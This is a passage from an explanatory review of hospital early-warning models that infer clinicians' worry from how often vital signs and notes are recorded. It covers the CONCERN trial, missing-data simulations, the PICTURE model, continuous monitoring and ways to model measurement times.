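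The reviewers examined only cases that nurses had flagged, so the 77% measures how often worry was justified, not how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed. The nurses also stated their worry on a form, so the study supports the value of worry itself but does not test whether recording frequency is a good substitute for asking them.

The same forms recorded what happened when a nurse's worry rose during a shift:

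| Worry rose to | Nurse called a provider | Provider came to the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 97% | 38% |
| 4 | 98% | 43% |

These figures weaken the argument. At this hospital, nurses nearly always told providers when they were seriously worried, but the providers usually did not come to the bedside. Some may have dealt with the problem by phone, and filling in the form may have prompted some of the calls. Even so, a score that gives doctors the same information would help only if those who did not come after a phone call would come after seeing the score on a screen. The argument is stronger when a nurse is concerned enough to check on the patient more often but not enough to call.

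### From charting habits to a prediction

Rossetti and her colleagues call their method healthcare process modelling. Developers look for patterns in how clinicians use the record system, interpret those patterns as signs of what the clinicians know or have decided, and test whether the patterns predict outcomes. For example, a nurse may record vital signs every two hours on a ward where policy requires them every six. Since no rule required the extra sets, the developers infer that the nurse was concerned, and then check whether patients with extra recordings deteriorate more often.

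Rossetti and colleagues found that how often nurses recorded breathing rate and how often they commented on oxygen saturation were consistently strong signals. Breathing rate is the only vital sign that hospital staff measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so an extra entry usually means that someone chose to stand at the bedside and count. Nurses typically comment on oxygen saturation to tell the doctor that they keep having to turn up the oxygen to hold the reading at a normal level. The reading alone doesn't show this increase, since it can be 96% on one litre of oxygen a minute or on six. NEWS2 doesn't show it either, because it adds two points for any amount of supplemental oxygen.

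The researchers drew on the records of about 312,000 patients at two American medical centres from 2015 to 2018, excluding patients in hospice or palliative care. They counted entries and disregarded the values. The second version of the model had 55 inputs:

- 14 for how often nurses recorded vital signs, with separate counts for common and uncommon times of day
- 10 for comments on vital signs, divided in the same way
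- 6 for notes written, as-needed medication given and scheduled medication withheld, also divided by time
- 21 for topics in nursing notes, such as chest pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern
- 4 for the month, weekday, hour and time in hospital

The model gives each patient a green, yellow or red score. Rossetti and colleagues tested these scores against the first occurrence of death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, unanticipated transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team, which hospitals send to patients who suddenly deteriorate. At any given moment, patients with a red score were 13.3 times as likely to have one of these events as those with a green score, and patients with a yellow score were 3.4 times as likely.

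One statistical model combined CONCERN with NEWS and an older score of the same type, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). In that model, a red CONCERN score multiplied the risk by 6.7, a high MEWS by 1.7 and a high NEWS by 1.6. MEWS and NEWS use many of the same vital signs, so including both makes each look less predictive than it would alone. But a patient who scored high on both would have only about 2.8 times the risk (1.74 × 1.59), well below 6.7. The documentation patterns evidently contained information that the two scores did not. Some of that information may be about what staff will do next, since a nurse's worry is a frequent reason for calling the rapid response team, and such a call counts as an event.

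CONCERN's developers often say that it predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. The figure comes from a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a score x points to an event h hours later:

L(x, h) = P(x | event h hours later) ÷ P(x | no event h hours later)

Rossetti and colleagues found that a red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event was about as informative as a high MEWS or NEWS six hours before. They compared the scores by a ratio: the share of patients with a coming event who have a high score, divided by the share of other patients who do. If 10% of patients who will have an event in 48 hours are red now, compared with 1% of other patients, the ratio is 10. The 42-hour difference is not CONCERN's average lead over the other scores, which would have to be measured by comparing each score's first alert in the same patients. The ratio also depends on where developers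 set the thresholds. The trial protocol aims for red scores in only 2–3% of patients, and a stricter threshold for NEWS would normally raise its ratio too.

Nor is it a head start over the nurse, who, as Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge, already knows about the danger.

When 17 nurses and 6 doctors tried a prototype on six simulated patients, several recognised their own habits in the patterns, and they thought the score would help them decide which patients to see first. They also had doubts, partly because nurses sometimes enter several hours of data in one batch, so the warning may come late. Some participants worried that the score ignored the actual values, or that it would draw staff towards the computer and away from patients.

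### Models that use the timing of entries

The most direct test is to give a model only the times when staff made entries. Fu, Knaplund and colleagues did this for 6,720 intensive-care stays in *Utilizing timestamps of longitudinal electronic health record data to classify clinical deterioration* (2021). They sorted 830,578 timestamps of vital signs, comments, nursing notes and orders (about 124 per stay) into equal time steps. They then trained logistic regressions, random forests (collections of decision trees) and recurrent neural networks to identify patients who would die, have a cardiac arrest or need a rapid response call.

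The best model, a recurrent network, caught 44% of the events at the threshold Fu and colleagues report, and 9% of its alerts were correct, or about ten false alerts for each correct one. Its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of alerts that are correct averaged over all thresholds, was 0.101 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.137). Random guessing would score the share of cases that end in an event, so 0.101 is about ten times chance if events make up 1% of cases and barely above chance if they make up 9%. The network recovered some information from timing alone, but far too little to guide care by itself. Some of that information came from doctors, who write most orders. Staff already watch intensive-care patients closely, so the result may not apply to ordinary wards, where a burst of checks stands out more.

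A later model combines the timing of measurements with their values. In *Vital Signs—Only Machine Learning Model for Acute Inpatient Deterioration*, Romero-Brufau, Smunyahirun and colleagues (2025) used Mayo Clinic records of breathing rate, heart rate, oxygen saturation and systolic blood pressure, along with age, sex and the time between measurements. They suggest that short gaps can reflect a nurse's worry. Four of the six authors work at Respiree, a company in Singapore, and they disclose that they submitted part of the manuscript to the country's intellectual property office. Respiree therefore has an interest in a good result.

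For each prediction, the model receives the median, minimum and maximum of every vital sign, and of the gaps between measurements, over the past hour. It receives the same summaries for the period from the start of the stay until 24 hours before. A change in how often staff measure is therefore easy for it to detect. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that the gaps significantly improved performance. With the threshold set to catch 73% of events, the results on patients whom the model had not seen in training were:

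| Site | AUROC | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rochester, Minnesota | 0.92 | 55% |
| Arizona | 0.86 | 32% |
| Florida | 0.83 | 9% |
| Mayo's rural hospitals | 0.79 | 13% |
| All sites | 0.87 | 30% |

Epic's deterioration index, a widely used commercial score, had an AUROC of 0.65 on the same data, and 8% of its alerts were correct.

The choice of outcome makes these results less impressive. Of the 4,011 events in the test data, 3,940 (98%) were rapid response calls, so the model was almost entirely predicting when staff would call for help. Staff worry can cause both the short gaps between readings and the call. In training, the developers also represented each deteriorating patient by the last measurement before the event. By then, staff may well have been taking readings every few minutes and about to call, and a model can learn to recognise that moment without learning much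 about the hours before it.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues removed any continuous ward stay with a gap of more than six hours between measurements, because they considered such patients probably stable. After this and other quality checks, 73,590 of 444,582 ward stays remained, about 17%. The six-hour rule would exclude patients whom NEWS2 puts on 12-hourly checks, so the model's performance on rarely checked patients is unknown.

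Many of the gaps between recordings are also too short to reflect a nurse's decision. A quarter were a minute or less, but measuring a set of vital signs by hand takes about five minutes, so much of the data probably came from monitors. In those records, a short gap may mean only that someone connected the patient to a monitor.

### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN has the strongest evidence of any system in this group, because its developers tested it in a randomised trial. Every hour, the software calculates a score from the previous 24 hours of a patient's record. Extra checks and changes in treatment both count towards the score. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who withholds metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is around 60 when it is usually around 90. A pulse of 60 earns no points under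 NEWS2, but withholding the drug shows that the nurse thought the pulse was low for this patient.

The score appears as a green, yellow or red icon in the list of patients that nurses and doctors see when they log in, and does not interrupt them with an alarm. Double-clicking opens a page showing which factors determined the score and how it has changed over up to three days. In the protocol, Rossetti and colleagues describe yellow as arguably the most important colour, because it marks patients at increased risk who do not yet show signs of active deterioration. They aimed for 20–25% of patients to be yellow.

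In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 hospital units, 37 to display the score and 37 to continue with usual care. Randomising whole units (a cluster-randomised design) avoids asking a nurse to use the score for one patient and ignore it for the next. The units were in four hospitals across two health systems in the northeastern United States. Each system ran the trial for a year, one starting in October 2020 and the other in October 2021. Both groups had the same procedures for responding to deterioration.

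The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. It left out stays of 24 hours or less, patients in palliative care, and patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any of the trial's events occurred. It followed each patient until the first event:

| First event | Score displayed (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
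| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Discharge alive | 30,754 (93.1%) | 25,521 (91.6%) | 1.11 (1.09–1.13) |

At any given moment, a patient on a unit with the score was 35.6% less likely to die than a similar patient under usual care, based on the hazard ratio. Unanticipated transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely. Rossetti and colleagues think that earlier transfers gave doctors time to treat patients before they became too ill. That would fit the idea that the score reflects nurses' concern. There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions.

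Average stays were 6.6 days with the score and 7.2 days without it. Rossetti and colleagues describe this as an 11.2% reduction, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to 8.6%.

Few randomised trials of early warning systems have found any effect on patients, so a fall of a third in the risk of death deserves close scrutiny. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, calculates from the death rates that one death is avoided for every 250 patients. But the five rows of the table add up to the number of stays in each group, so the table includes a death only if it was the patient's first event. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there appears under transfers. Since the score increased transfers, some of the apparent fall in deaths could be deaths that were counted as transfers, not prevented.

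This probably does not explain the whole difference. At the usual-care rates, the group with the score would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so even if all 58 had died in intensive care, there would still have been 75 fewer deaths. This is only a rough check, because it ignores the trial's statistical adjustments and assumes that the other transferred patients were no sicker than those in the usual-care group. A count of all hospital deaths, including those after transfer, would be more convincing.

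Excluding patients with a do-not-resuscitate order raises a similar problem. If a red score led doctors to discuss end-of-life care sooner, more dying patients would have been excluded from the analysis on the units with the score, which alone would have lowered recorded deaths there.

The confidence interval may also be too narrow. Patients on one unit share staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be similar, and 446 deaths across 74 units normally give less information than 446 unrelated deaths. If the deaths were unrelated, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio would be about √(1/181 + 1/265) = 0.096, which gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.78. The published interval is the same, although Rossetti and colleagues say they allowed for clustering. Units may have differed very little once the analysis had accounted for their patients, but if they did differ, the true uncertainty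 is larger.

The groups also differed, with 12 of the 21 intensive-care units and slightly more long-term illness in the usual-care group. Adjusting for both hardly changed the hazard ratio for death, which went from 0.636 to 0.644. The sepsis result is less certain. Adjustment moved it from 0.82 to 0.93, close to no effect, and the protocol did not list sepsis as an outcome. The sepsis label also depends on what staff order, and staff could see the score, which may have influenced their orders.

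Rossetti explains that the team had planned to compare whole units before and after the score was introduced, but switched to comparing individual patients because so many moved between units. Rossetti and colleagues list disruption from the pandemic as a limitation and caution that results may differ at hospitals elsewhere, particularly in countries with different nursing practices.

### After the trial

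The developers are now introducing CONCERN at more hospitals. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* describes grants to bring it to Vanderbilt University, Washington University and the remaining Mass General Brigham hospitals, and to adapt it for emergency departments and children's wards. A study of adult wards in five health systems is due to run until January 2027. At a rural hospital, the score agreed with experts' reading of the charts for 97% of 265 patients. This is reassuring about usability, but it does not show that CONCERN finds problems the nurses missed, because the experts were reading the nurses' own charts.

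Other researchers have tested the general approach on data from 208 American hospitals. Columbia University reports that documentation patterns predicted deterioration there too, which makes it less likely that the original result reflected the habits of two health systems. The same team has since studied a model that combines clinical values with nurses' documentation patterns and, according to Columbia University, found potential value in using the two together (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*).

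Two follow-up analyses of the trial covered patients who went to intensive care. Among 1,013 stays with an unanticipated transfer, patients from wards that displayed the score were less likely to die and went home sooner. Earlier transfer may have saved lives, or the score may have led doctors to transfer patients who were less ill, which would lower the death rate among transferred patients even if nobody benefited. The other analysis covered only 54 patients with sepsis, and there were no survivors among those transferred more than 36 hours after their score rose. Delay may have harmed them, but the group is too small to distinguish the effect of delay from that of other differences between the patients.

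In a favourable commentary on the trial for JournalFeed, Peter Liu says he hopes to use a similar system but advises hospitals to increase their intensive-care capacity first. Hospitals whose intensive-care beds are already full would struggle to absorb a quarter more unanticipated transfers.

Using the score can also change the data it depends on. Nurses may chart differently if they know their entries affect a colour on the screen, so the team originally planned to update the model every three months. Rossetti reports that an interim check at the first health system found no need for an update, so the same version ran throughout. Hospitals that adopt the score will still need recording habits to stay reasonably stable.

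### Passing on concern and finding missed patients

The trial compared a complete system with usual care. Staff on the units with the score received a coloured icon, an explanation of each prediction, and training in how to use both. The score was based on medication decisions and other nursing records as well as the frequency of vital signs. In the version that Rossetti and her colleagues described in 2021, vital-sign frequency supplied only 14 of the 55 inputs. We therefore cannot tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from recording frequency. Measuring that would require a third group of units with the same display and training, but with a score that excluded vital-sign frequency.

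Comparing CONCERN with worry ratings that nurses enter directly, as they did on paper in the 2019 study, would test whether the model is needed at all. Rossetti and colleagues object that entering ratings adds to nurses' paperwork, whereas CONCERN uses entries they already make. The objection is fair, but a rating takes seconds, and a busy shift or a change in ward policy does not distort it. If ratings worked as well as CONCERN, the main reason to infer worry from charting would be convenience.

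An earlier trial is consistent with the idea that it matters who receives an alert. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), 10.4% of the patients who triggered an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others, so the alerts identified patients at high risk. But notifying a nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care, perhaps because the nurses already knew these patients were at risk. In the CONCERN trial, doctors also saw the score, which might explain the different results, but so might the many other differences between the trials.

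In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says the system makes nurses' "expert instincts visible to the entire care team". The trial supports that claim. The claim that CONCERN predicts deterioration two days earlier than other scores is easily mistaken for the stronger claim that it finds problems before anyone at the bedside does.

A model can predict an event before it happens but after staff already suspect that the patient is deteriorating. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives an example from intensive care. Staff suspect deterioration at 09:00 and order a lactate test, then start a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure at 11:00. A model that registers the order can raise an alert at 09:05, almost two hours before the treatment but five minutes after staff suspected the problem. That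 alert might still be useful to a doctor elsewhere in the hospital. But if the staff had suspected nothing, they would not have ordered the test, and the model would have had no order to detect.

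## The case for keeping recording frequency out of the model

Hospitals also want to find patients nobody is worried about yet. Developers who see this as the main purpose of a warning system argue that the model should depend on the patient's physiology and ignore what staff do. Moorman (2022), in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, prefers signals that "tell us more about the patient than the clinician". Moorman cites earlier research in which much of the predictive power of hospital records came from the orders doctors placed on the day of admission. A model that relies on those orders may only follow the doctors' thinking, and delays in entering vital signs make its predictions even later.

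Recording habits also vary between hospitals. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* notes that hospitals do not all collect the same information, because their practices and devices differ. The model itself can also change recording habits. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) points out that a model that uses missing values as a predictor needs values to keep going missing for the same reasons, and that this may stop once clinicians learn which variables are predictive. Suppose a model treats the absence of a lactate test as a sign of lower risk. If doctors come to see lactate as important and order the test for everyone, the predicted risk for healthy patients can rise although their health has not changed. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of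 bloodstream infections from catheters, found that missing values helped to predict the outcome but urges caution about using them as inputs, for the same reason.

### A simulation with synthetic patients

Gillies, Taylor and colleagues (2020) showed in *Demonstrating the Consequences of Learning Missingness Patterns in Early Warning Systems* how badly a model can fail when it has learned which values tend to be missing. They used University of Michigan records, in which sicker patients had fewer missing values. Lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis or shock, was missing for 67% of patients without an adverse event and 25% of patients with one. Albumin, a blood protein, was missing for 41% and 12%, respectively.

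Models built from decision trees learn such patterns easily, because a tree can isolate the value used to fill in missing measurements, such as the average pulse of 83.7. On the Michigan records, a tree would learn that patients with a filled-in lactate value are usually safe.

Nobody can tell from real records how much harm this does, because the unmeasured values are unknown. Gillies and colleagues therefore generated synthetic patients with a variational autoencoder, a pair of linked neural networks. The first compresses a patient's record into a short list of numbers, with some random variation, and the second is trained to rebuild the record from that list. Training normally penalises every difference between the original and rebuilt records, but the difference can't be calculated for values that nobody measured. The researchers wrote a custom loss function (the formula for the penalty)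 to account for the high proportion of missing values. After training, the second network can turn random lists of numbers into plausible new patient records with no gaps.

The researchers could then delete values in a chosen pattern, train a model, and test it on synthetic patients whose gaps followed the same pattern or a different one. In one experiment, the missing rate differed by 80 percentage points between patients with and without an adverse event:

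| How the researchers filled gaps | Accuracy, same gaps as in training | Accuracy, complete test records | Alerts correct, same gaps | Alerts correct, complete test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaps at any stage | 77% | 77% | 69% | 69% |
| Average healthy value | 90% | 59% | 83% | 37% |
| Extreme value | 90% | 74% | 75% | 25% |
| Random healthy value | 77% | 78% | 64% | 65% |

With complete data, the model was right about 77% of patients. When the researchers deleted at least four-fifths of one group's values and filled the gaps with a healthy average, accuracy rose to 90%. Deleting values cannot make a patient's physiology clearer, so the improvement came from the pattern of missing values. When the same model received complete records, as it might in a hospital that tests everyone, its accuracy fell to 59%.

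Filling gaps with random healthy values gave nearly the same results as complete data, whether or not the test records had gaps. These values are spread across the normal range, so a tree cannot separate them from real measurements. The method may also have suited this experiment. If most gaps were in healthy patients' records, as they were in the real data, a random healthy value was usually a fair guess, but it would hide the illness of a sick patient with a missing test.

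Another experiment used half of Michigan's real missing rates. XGBoost, with each gap filled by an extreme value, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.62 when the test data had the same pattern of gaps as the training data. This fell to 0.20 for the same patients when those with and without events had equal missing rates in the test data. A random forest fell from 0.45 to 0.25. Doubling the missing rate in the test data improved the tree-based models, which makes sense only if they were using the gaps. At a quarter of Michigan's rates, XGBoost still fell sharply (0.50 to 0.23), but the random forest fell only slightly (0.31 to 0.26).

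Bayesian regression imputation prevented the models from learning the pattern. It predicts each missing value from the patient's other values, so the filled-in lactate values differ between patients and a tree cannot identify them by a single number.

The simulation's 80-point difference is extreme; the widest in Michigan's real data was 42 points, for lactate. A more serious limitation here is that the gaps were mostly in blood tests. Heart rate was missing for fewer than one patient in a thousand in either group, because a ward patient almost always has an earlier reading to carry forward. A patient with four pulse readings this morning and a patient with one both have a pulse in the record, so there is nothing to impute. The simulation is strong evidence that models can learn from absent blood tests, but its remedy does little about differences in how often staff record vital signs.

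### The PICTURE model

Gillies and colleagues used these findings to build PICTURE (Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events), an early warning model for general wards. They developed and tested it on 133,089 hospital stays. It had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the next best method they tried, a logistic regression. Five of the eight authors have filed for a patent on the methods, so they have an interest in the result. The team also released the autoencoder for other researchers to use.

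Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) describe a later version of the model in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. They divided the training records into eight-hour windows, carried the latest values forward, filled the remaining gaps by Bayesian regression, and trained XGBoost on the result. They left out most information about treatment for the same reasons that Gillies and colleagues gave against missingness indicators: care differs between hospitals, and a score that reflects that care may give clinicians less new information.

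On patients it had not seen in training, PICTURE had a higher AUROC than either of two widely used scores:

| Test | PICTURE | Epic's deterioration index | NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,740 stays in 2019, a prediction every 15 minutes | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| The same stays, highest score per stay | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 607 stays with COVID-19, a prediction every 15 minutes | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

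A model without missingness indicators or most treatment data can evidently still compete with the scores that hospitals use. The comparison doesn't measure how leaving out these inputs affected PICTURE's performance, which would require testing a version that included them. PICTURE was also trained on earlier patients from the same hospital, while the scores it was compared with were off-the-shelf.

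Recording frequency can still influence PICTURE. Its five most influential inputs include the lowest oxygen saturation and the highest level of oxygen support in the past 24 hours, which both depend partly on how many readings staff recorded. Staff also decide whether to give oxygen support or a fluid bolus (a rapid infusion), which is another input. In 1,000 of the 1,337 stays with an adverse event in the 2019 test data, the first event was a transfer to intensive care, which depends on staff noticing a problem.

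The Michigan team has since adapted the model for children. According to the trial registration, *Predicting ICU Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events (PICTURE)-Pediatric* (2025), staff in a pilot study at Mott Children's Hospital will use its scores in morning rounds and handover notes.

### Other ways to remove it from ordinary records

The simplest step is to give the model no counts, time gaps or missingness indicators. NEWS2 uses none of these. For a trained model, however, this removes only the most obvious of the six ways recording frequency can enter the model. The model can still infer it from runs of carried-forward values or from daily maxima, so developers also have to change the data.

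**A fixed time grid.** The developer divides each stay into equal slots, keeps the latest value in each, and carries the previous value forward when a slot is empty. Every patient then supplies the same number of rows per day, so frequently checked patients no longer dominate training, and a recurrent network makes the same number of updates for everyone. How much trace of recording frequency remains depends on the length of the slots:

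| Slot length | Slots in a day | Slots with a new value, hourly checks | Slots with a new value, 12-hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With hourly slots, a patient on 12-hourly checks has long runs of identical values. Using 12-hour slots removes these runs, at least if staff keep to the schedule, but it also removes most of the information about how fast a patient is changing. Keeping each slot's maximum instead of its latest value would make the model's inputs depend on recording frequency again. If the outcome is transfer to intensive care, staff still influence it however the slots are defined.

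A model trained on a fixed time grid may be tested without one. Cummings and colleagues trained PICTURE on eight-hour windows, but their main test added a row whenever new data arrived. This seems to have mattered little, since the AUROC was 0.821 in that test and 0.819 with a prediction every 15 minutes, although the second test covered fewer stays.

In **random thinning**, the developer deletes some measurements from the training records so that the model cannot rely on how many there are. Thinning every patient to two measurements a day removes the difference in counts. Deleting half of everyone's measurements would not, because a patient with 24 a day would still have 12 times as many as a patient with 2. Thinning to two a day also evens out the maxima, so in the earlier example a stable patient's expected highest heart rate would be 86 however often staff had checked. But it discards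 22 of the 24 readings from the patients in most danger. As a compromise, the developer could delete a different random share of each patient's measurements, which would make the count less informative without discarding so many.

No published early warning model appears to use thinning during training. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) uses it to test already trained models, cutting the measurements to 50% and then 25% of their original number. This can show whether a model depends on the amount of data, but it doesn't reduce that dependence.

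A developer could keep only the vital signs from scheduled rounds, such as those behind the early-morning and late-evening peaks in Portsmouth. Patients would then have similar numbers of readings at similar times, which would address the problems with counts, gaps, maxima and extra rows together. But the model would lose the newest readings when they matter most. At 14:00, it would still have only the 06:30 values for a patient whom nurses had checked hourly since 10:00.

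Routine checks are also hard to identify, because staff seldom record why they made a check. CONCERN separates entries made at common and uncommon times of day and counts both. Other models could use the same division to exclude entries made at uncommon times, but no published vital-sign model seems to do this.

The nearest example uses blood tests. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models*, predicted transfer to intensive care or death in the next 12 hours, using 105,198 stays at Duke University Hospital. They classed five tests, including sodium and potassium, as routine, and seven, including lactate, as tests that doctors order for a particular reason. Models with either group alone did worse than models with all twelve tests. But the seven selective tests alone did not predict significantly better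 than the five routine ones, so a developer who keeps only routine tests may not be giving up the more useful group.

Even the five routine tests reflected staff behaviour, as patients who deteriorated had them about 25% more often after allowing for length of stay. A recurrent network given only these tests did best with methods that preserved information about which results were missing.

### What removal costs

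If recording practice stays the same, hiding the gaps usually lowers measured accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared several ways of handling missing blood tests. Conditional imputation, which draws a plausible value from the patient's other values, did worst with every type of model. The Bayesian regression that Gillies and colleagues recommend takes a similar approach. For the recurrent network, the best methods kept the gaps visible, for example by treating "unknown" as a category alongside low, normal and high. For simpler models, the best method was to carry the last value forward and assume a normal result if there was none.

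These results are compatible with the Michigan simulation. Sun and colleagues trained and tested their models at one hospital, over the same years and presumably with the same ordering habits. In the simulation, models that learned from gaps also did best under those conditions, and switching from healthy averages to random healthy values lowered accuracy from 90% to 77%. *Missingness as Signal* (2026) objects more generally that a model may discard part of the clinical signal if it treats missing values only as noise. As a compromise, some researchers design models to withstand changes in the pattern of missing values, as in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (2024).

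Imputation can also introduce errors of its own. Conditional imputation assumes that patients with the same recorded values have similar lactate levels whether or not anyone tested them. If L is lactate, V the other recorded values, and R is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest, the assumption is:

E(L | V, R = 0) = E(L | V, R = 1)

Imputation fails when doctors order a lactate test because of something not in the record, such as grey skin. Suppose that, among patients with normal vital signs, those who had the test averaged 3 mmol/l, which is above normal, and those who did not would have averaged 1. The imputation method can learn only from the tested patients, so it gives the others a lactate of about 3. Hundreds of healthy patients then have a falsely abnormal value in the data, and the prediction model underestimates the danger of a lactate of 3.

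Finally, a measurement that staff took because they were worried still reflects that worry after the developer has removed every count and filled every gap. Suppose 200 patients have a latest recorded pulse of 105. Half were measured on a routine round, and 4% of them deteriorate. The other half were measured in an extra check by a worried nurse, and 12% of them deteriorate. A model that receives only the pulse will predict an 8% risk for all 200, twice the risk of the patients on routine checks. If the hospital measured everyone's pulse every minute, it would find many more patients with a pulse of 105 whom nobody was worried about, and 8% would be too high for them.

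A grid or random thinning can only rearrange or delete measurements that staff chose to take, so neither solves this problem. Keeping only routine checks would help if the developer could identify them. Measuring everyone continuously would be a more thorough solution.

### Continuous monitoring

A bedside or wearable monitor keeps taking readings whether or not anyone is worried. The best evidence that these readings can help without data on staff behaviour comes from the care of premature babies. In the early stages of sepsis, their heart rate often varies less than usual, with brief slowings that may be too small to set off an alarm. Hospital records do not capture this pattern. In a large randomised trial published in 2011, Moorman's group calculated sepsis risk from the monitor signal alone and displayed it to staff. Deaths fell by more than 20%, although the system had no alarms and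 did not require staff to do anything.

So a score based purely on physiology has trial evidence, as CONCERN does. But the babies were in intensive care, where continuous monitoring is standard. Intensive care is also the setting for recent work such as *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, which calculates 40 inputs from four continuously measured vital signs.

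The results are less impressive on ordinary wards. Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues (*Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration*, 2023) studied two wards in a Dutch hospital that routinely gave every patient a wearable monitor. They compared the hospital's usual early warning score, calculated at periodic checks, with a commercial index calculated every minute. Over 1,529 admissions, 106 patients died or had an emergency team call, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or emergency surgery.

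| | Periodic score | Continuous index |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a warning beforehand | 51% | 55% |
| Warnings followed by an event | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Warnings per patient per day | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Median time from first warning to event | 5.2 hours | 8.3 hours |

The continuous index caught about as many events as the periodic score but gave more than seven times as many warnings. Its extra three hours of notice could be due to chance (p = 0.074). Peelen and colleagues think the study underestimates the benefit, because staff were acting on the periodic score and could already see the continuous readings. Only the periodic score included the patient's level of consciousness and oxygen supply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measuring more often.

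Staff behaviour still affects the outcome when a monitor records vital signs continuously. In a second study of the same wards, *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration*, Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues (2025) note that staff who respond to a warning may prevent the event it predicted, which makes a useful warning look false. They also found that clinical actions, such as unplanned changes in medication, increased more sharply than the minutes of abnormal readings in the last 12 hours before an intensive-care transfer, emergency surgery or death. Staff may have been responding to signs that the monitor could not measure.

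Even on these wards, 21% of the expected readings did not reach the database, and monitoring stopped early for 170 of the 1,529 patients (11%), for reasons including delirium, skin allergy and the start of palliative care. Delirium and palliative care, unlike an allergy to the device, are closely tied to a patient's risk, so a model could again learn from the absence of data.

Most hospitals are further from monitoring everyone, and Moorman cites the devices' cost and awkwardness as barriers. If a hospital has only a few monitors, staff will naturally give them to the patients they are worried about. Suppose the monitors on the ward of 1,000 went to the 135 patients whom staff were already watching closely. A model could then reach the same AUROC of 0.85 just by detecting who had a monitor, and the ten deteriorating patients among the other 865 would have no continuous readings.

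## The case for modelling how the measurements came about

Until every patient wears a monitor, staff will go on choosing when to measure vital signs. Some statisticians therefore argue that developers should treat measurement times as data and model them with a separate equation, rather than enter recording frequency as a plain input or try to remove it. The equation gives the rate at which staff take measurements, based on the protocol, the ward's routine and the patient's condition.

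Suppose that 5% of the patients on a ward are in trouble, and that staff take an average of 12 sets of vital signs a day from a patient in trouble and 6 from anyone else. If the checks happen at random times at those rates, a count of n sets in a day multiplies the odds that the patient is in trouble by

(12 ÷ 6)ⁿ × e^−(12 − 6)

For 14 sets, this factor is about 41, which raises the probability of trouble from 5% to 68%. If the hospital checked every patient twice as often, so that the averages became 24 and 12, the factor for 14 sets would fall to 0.10 and the probability of trouble to 0.5%. A model that had learned to treat 14 sets as dangerous would then raise false alarms, whereas a model with an equation for the measurement rate could be corrected by updating only the rates.

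The equation can also distinguish checks made because staff suspected deterioration from those made by protocol or routine, but only if it includes the right information. If it leaves out recent surgery, every patient who returns from theatre and has 14 routine checks is given a 68% probability of deteriorating.

### Prediction and explanation

Sisk and colleagues found 36 articles on bringing informative presence or informative observation into prediction models. They sorted the methods into three families:

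| Family | Methods | Example on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Derived predictors | Missingness indicators, counts and other summaries | Enter the number of sets as an input |
| Models for informative presence | A separate model for each pattern of missing values, or an equation for why values are missing | Use one model for patients with a lactate result and another for those without |
| Latent (hidden) structures | Groups of similar patients, hidden variables, hidden Markov models, joint models | Infer an unseen condition from both the values and their timing |

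Missingness indicators and summaries are the most common approach, used in 24 of the 36 articles. They are simple, but a count for the whole stay can miss a sudden burst of checks. Fitting a separate model to each pattern of missing inputs quickly becomes unmanageable, since ten inputs that can each be missing give 1,024 patterns. Latent structures can represent changes over time, but they need more assumptions and much more computation.

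The review also argues that prediction and explanation call for different approaches. *Analysis of longitudinal data with irregular observation times* (Pullenayegum, 2026) gives an example from research on mothers with HIV. The women were more likely to come to the clinic between scheduled visits when they were unwell, and an analysis that ignored this overestimated how common pneumonia was by a factor of two. Although the extra visits biased that estimate, knowing that a woman came without an appointment helps a doctor judge whether she has pneumonia.

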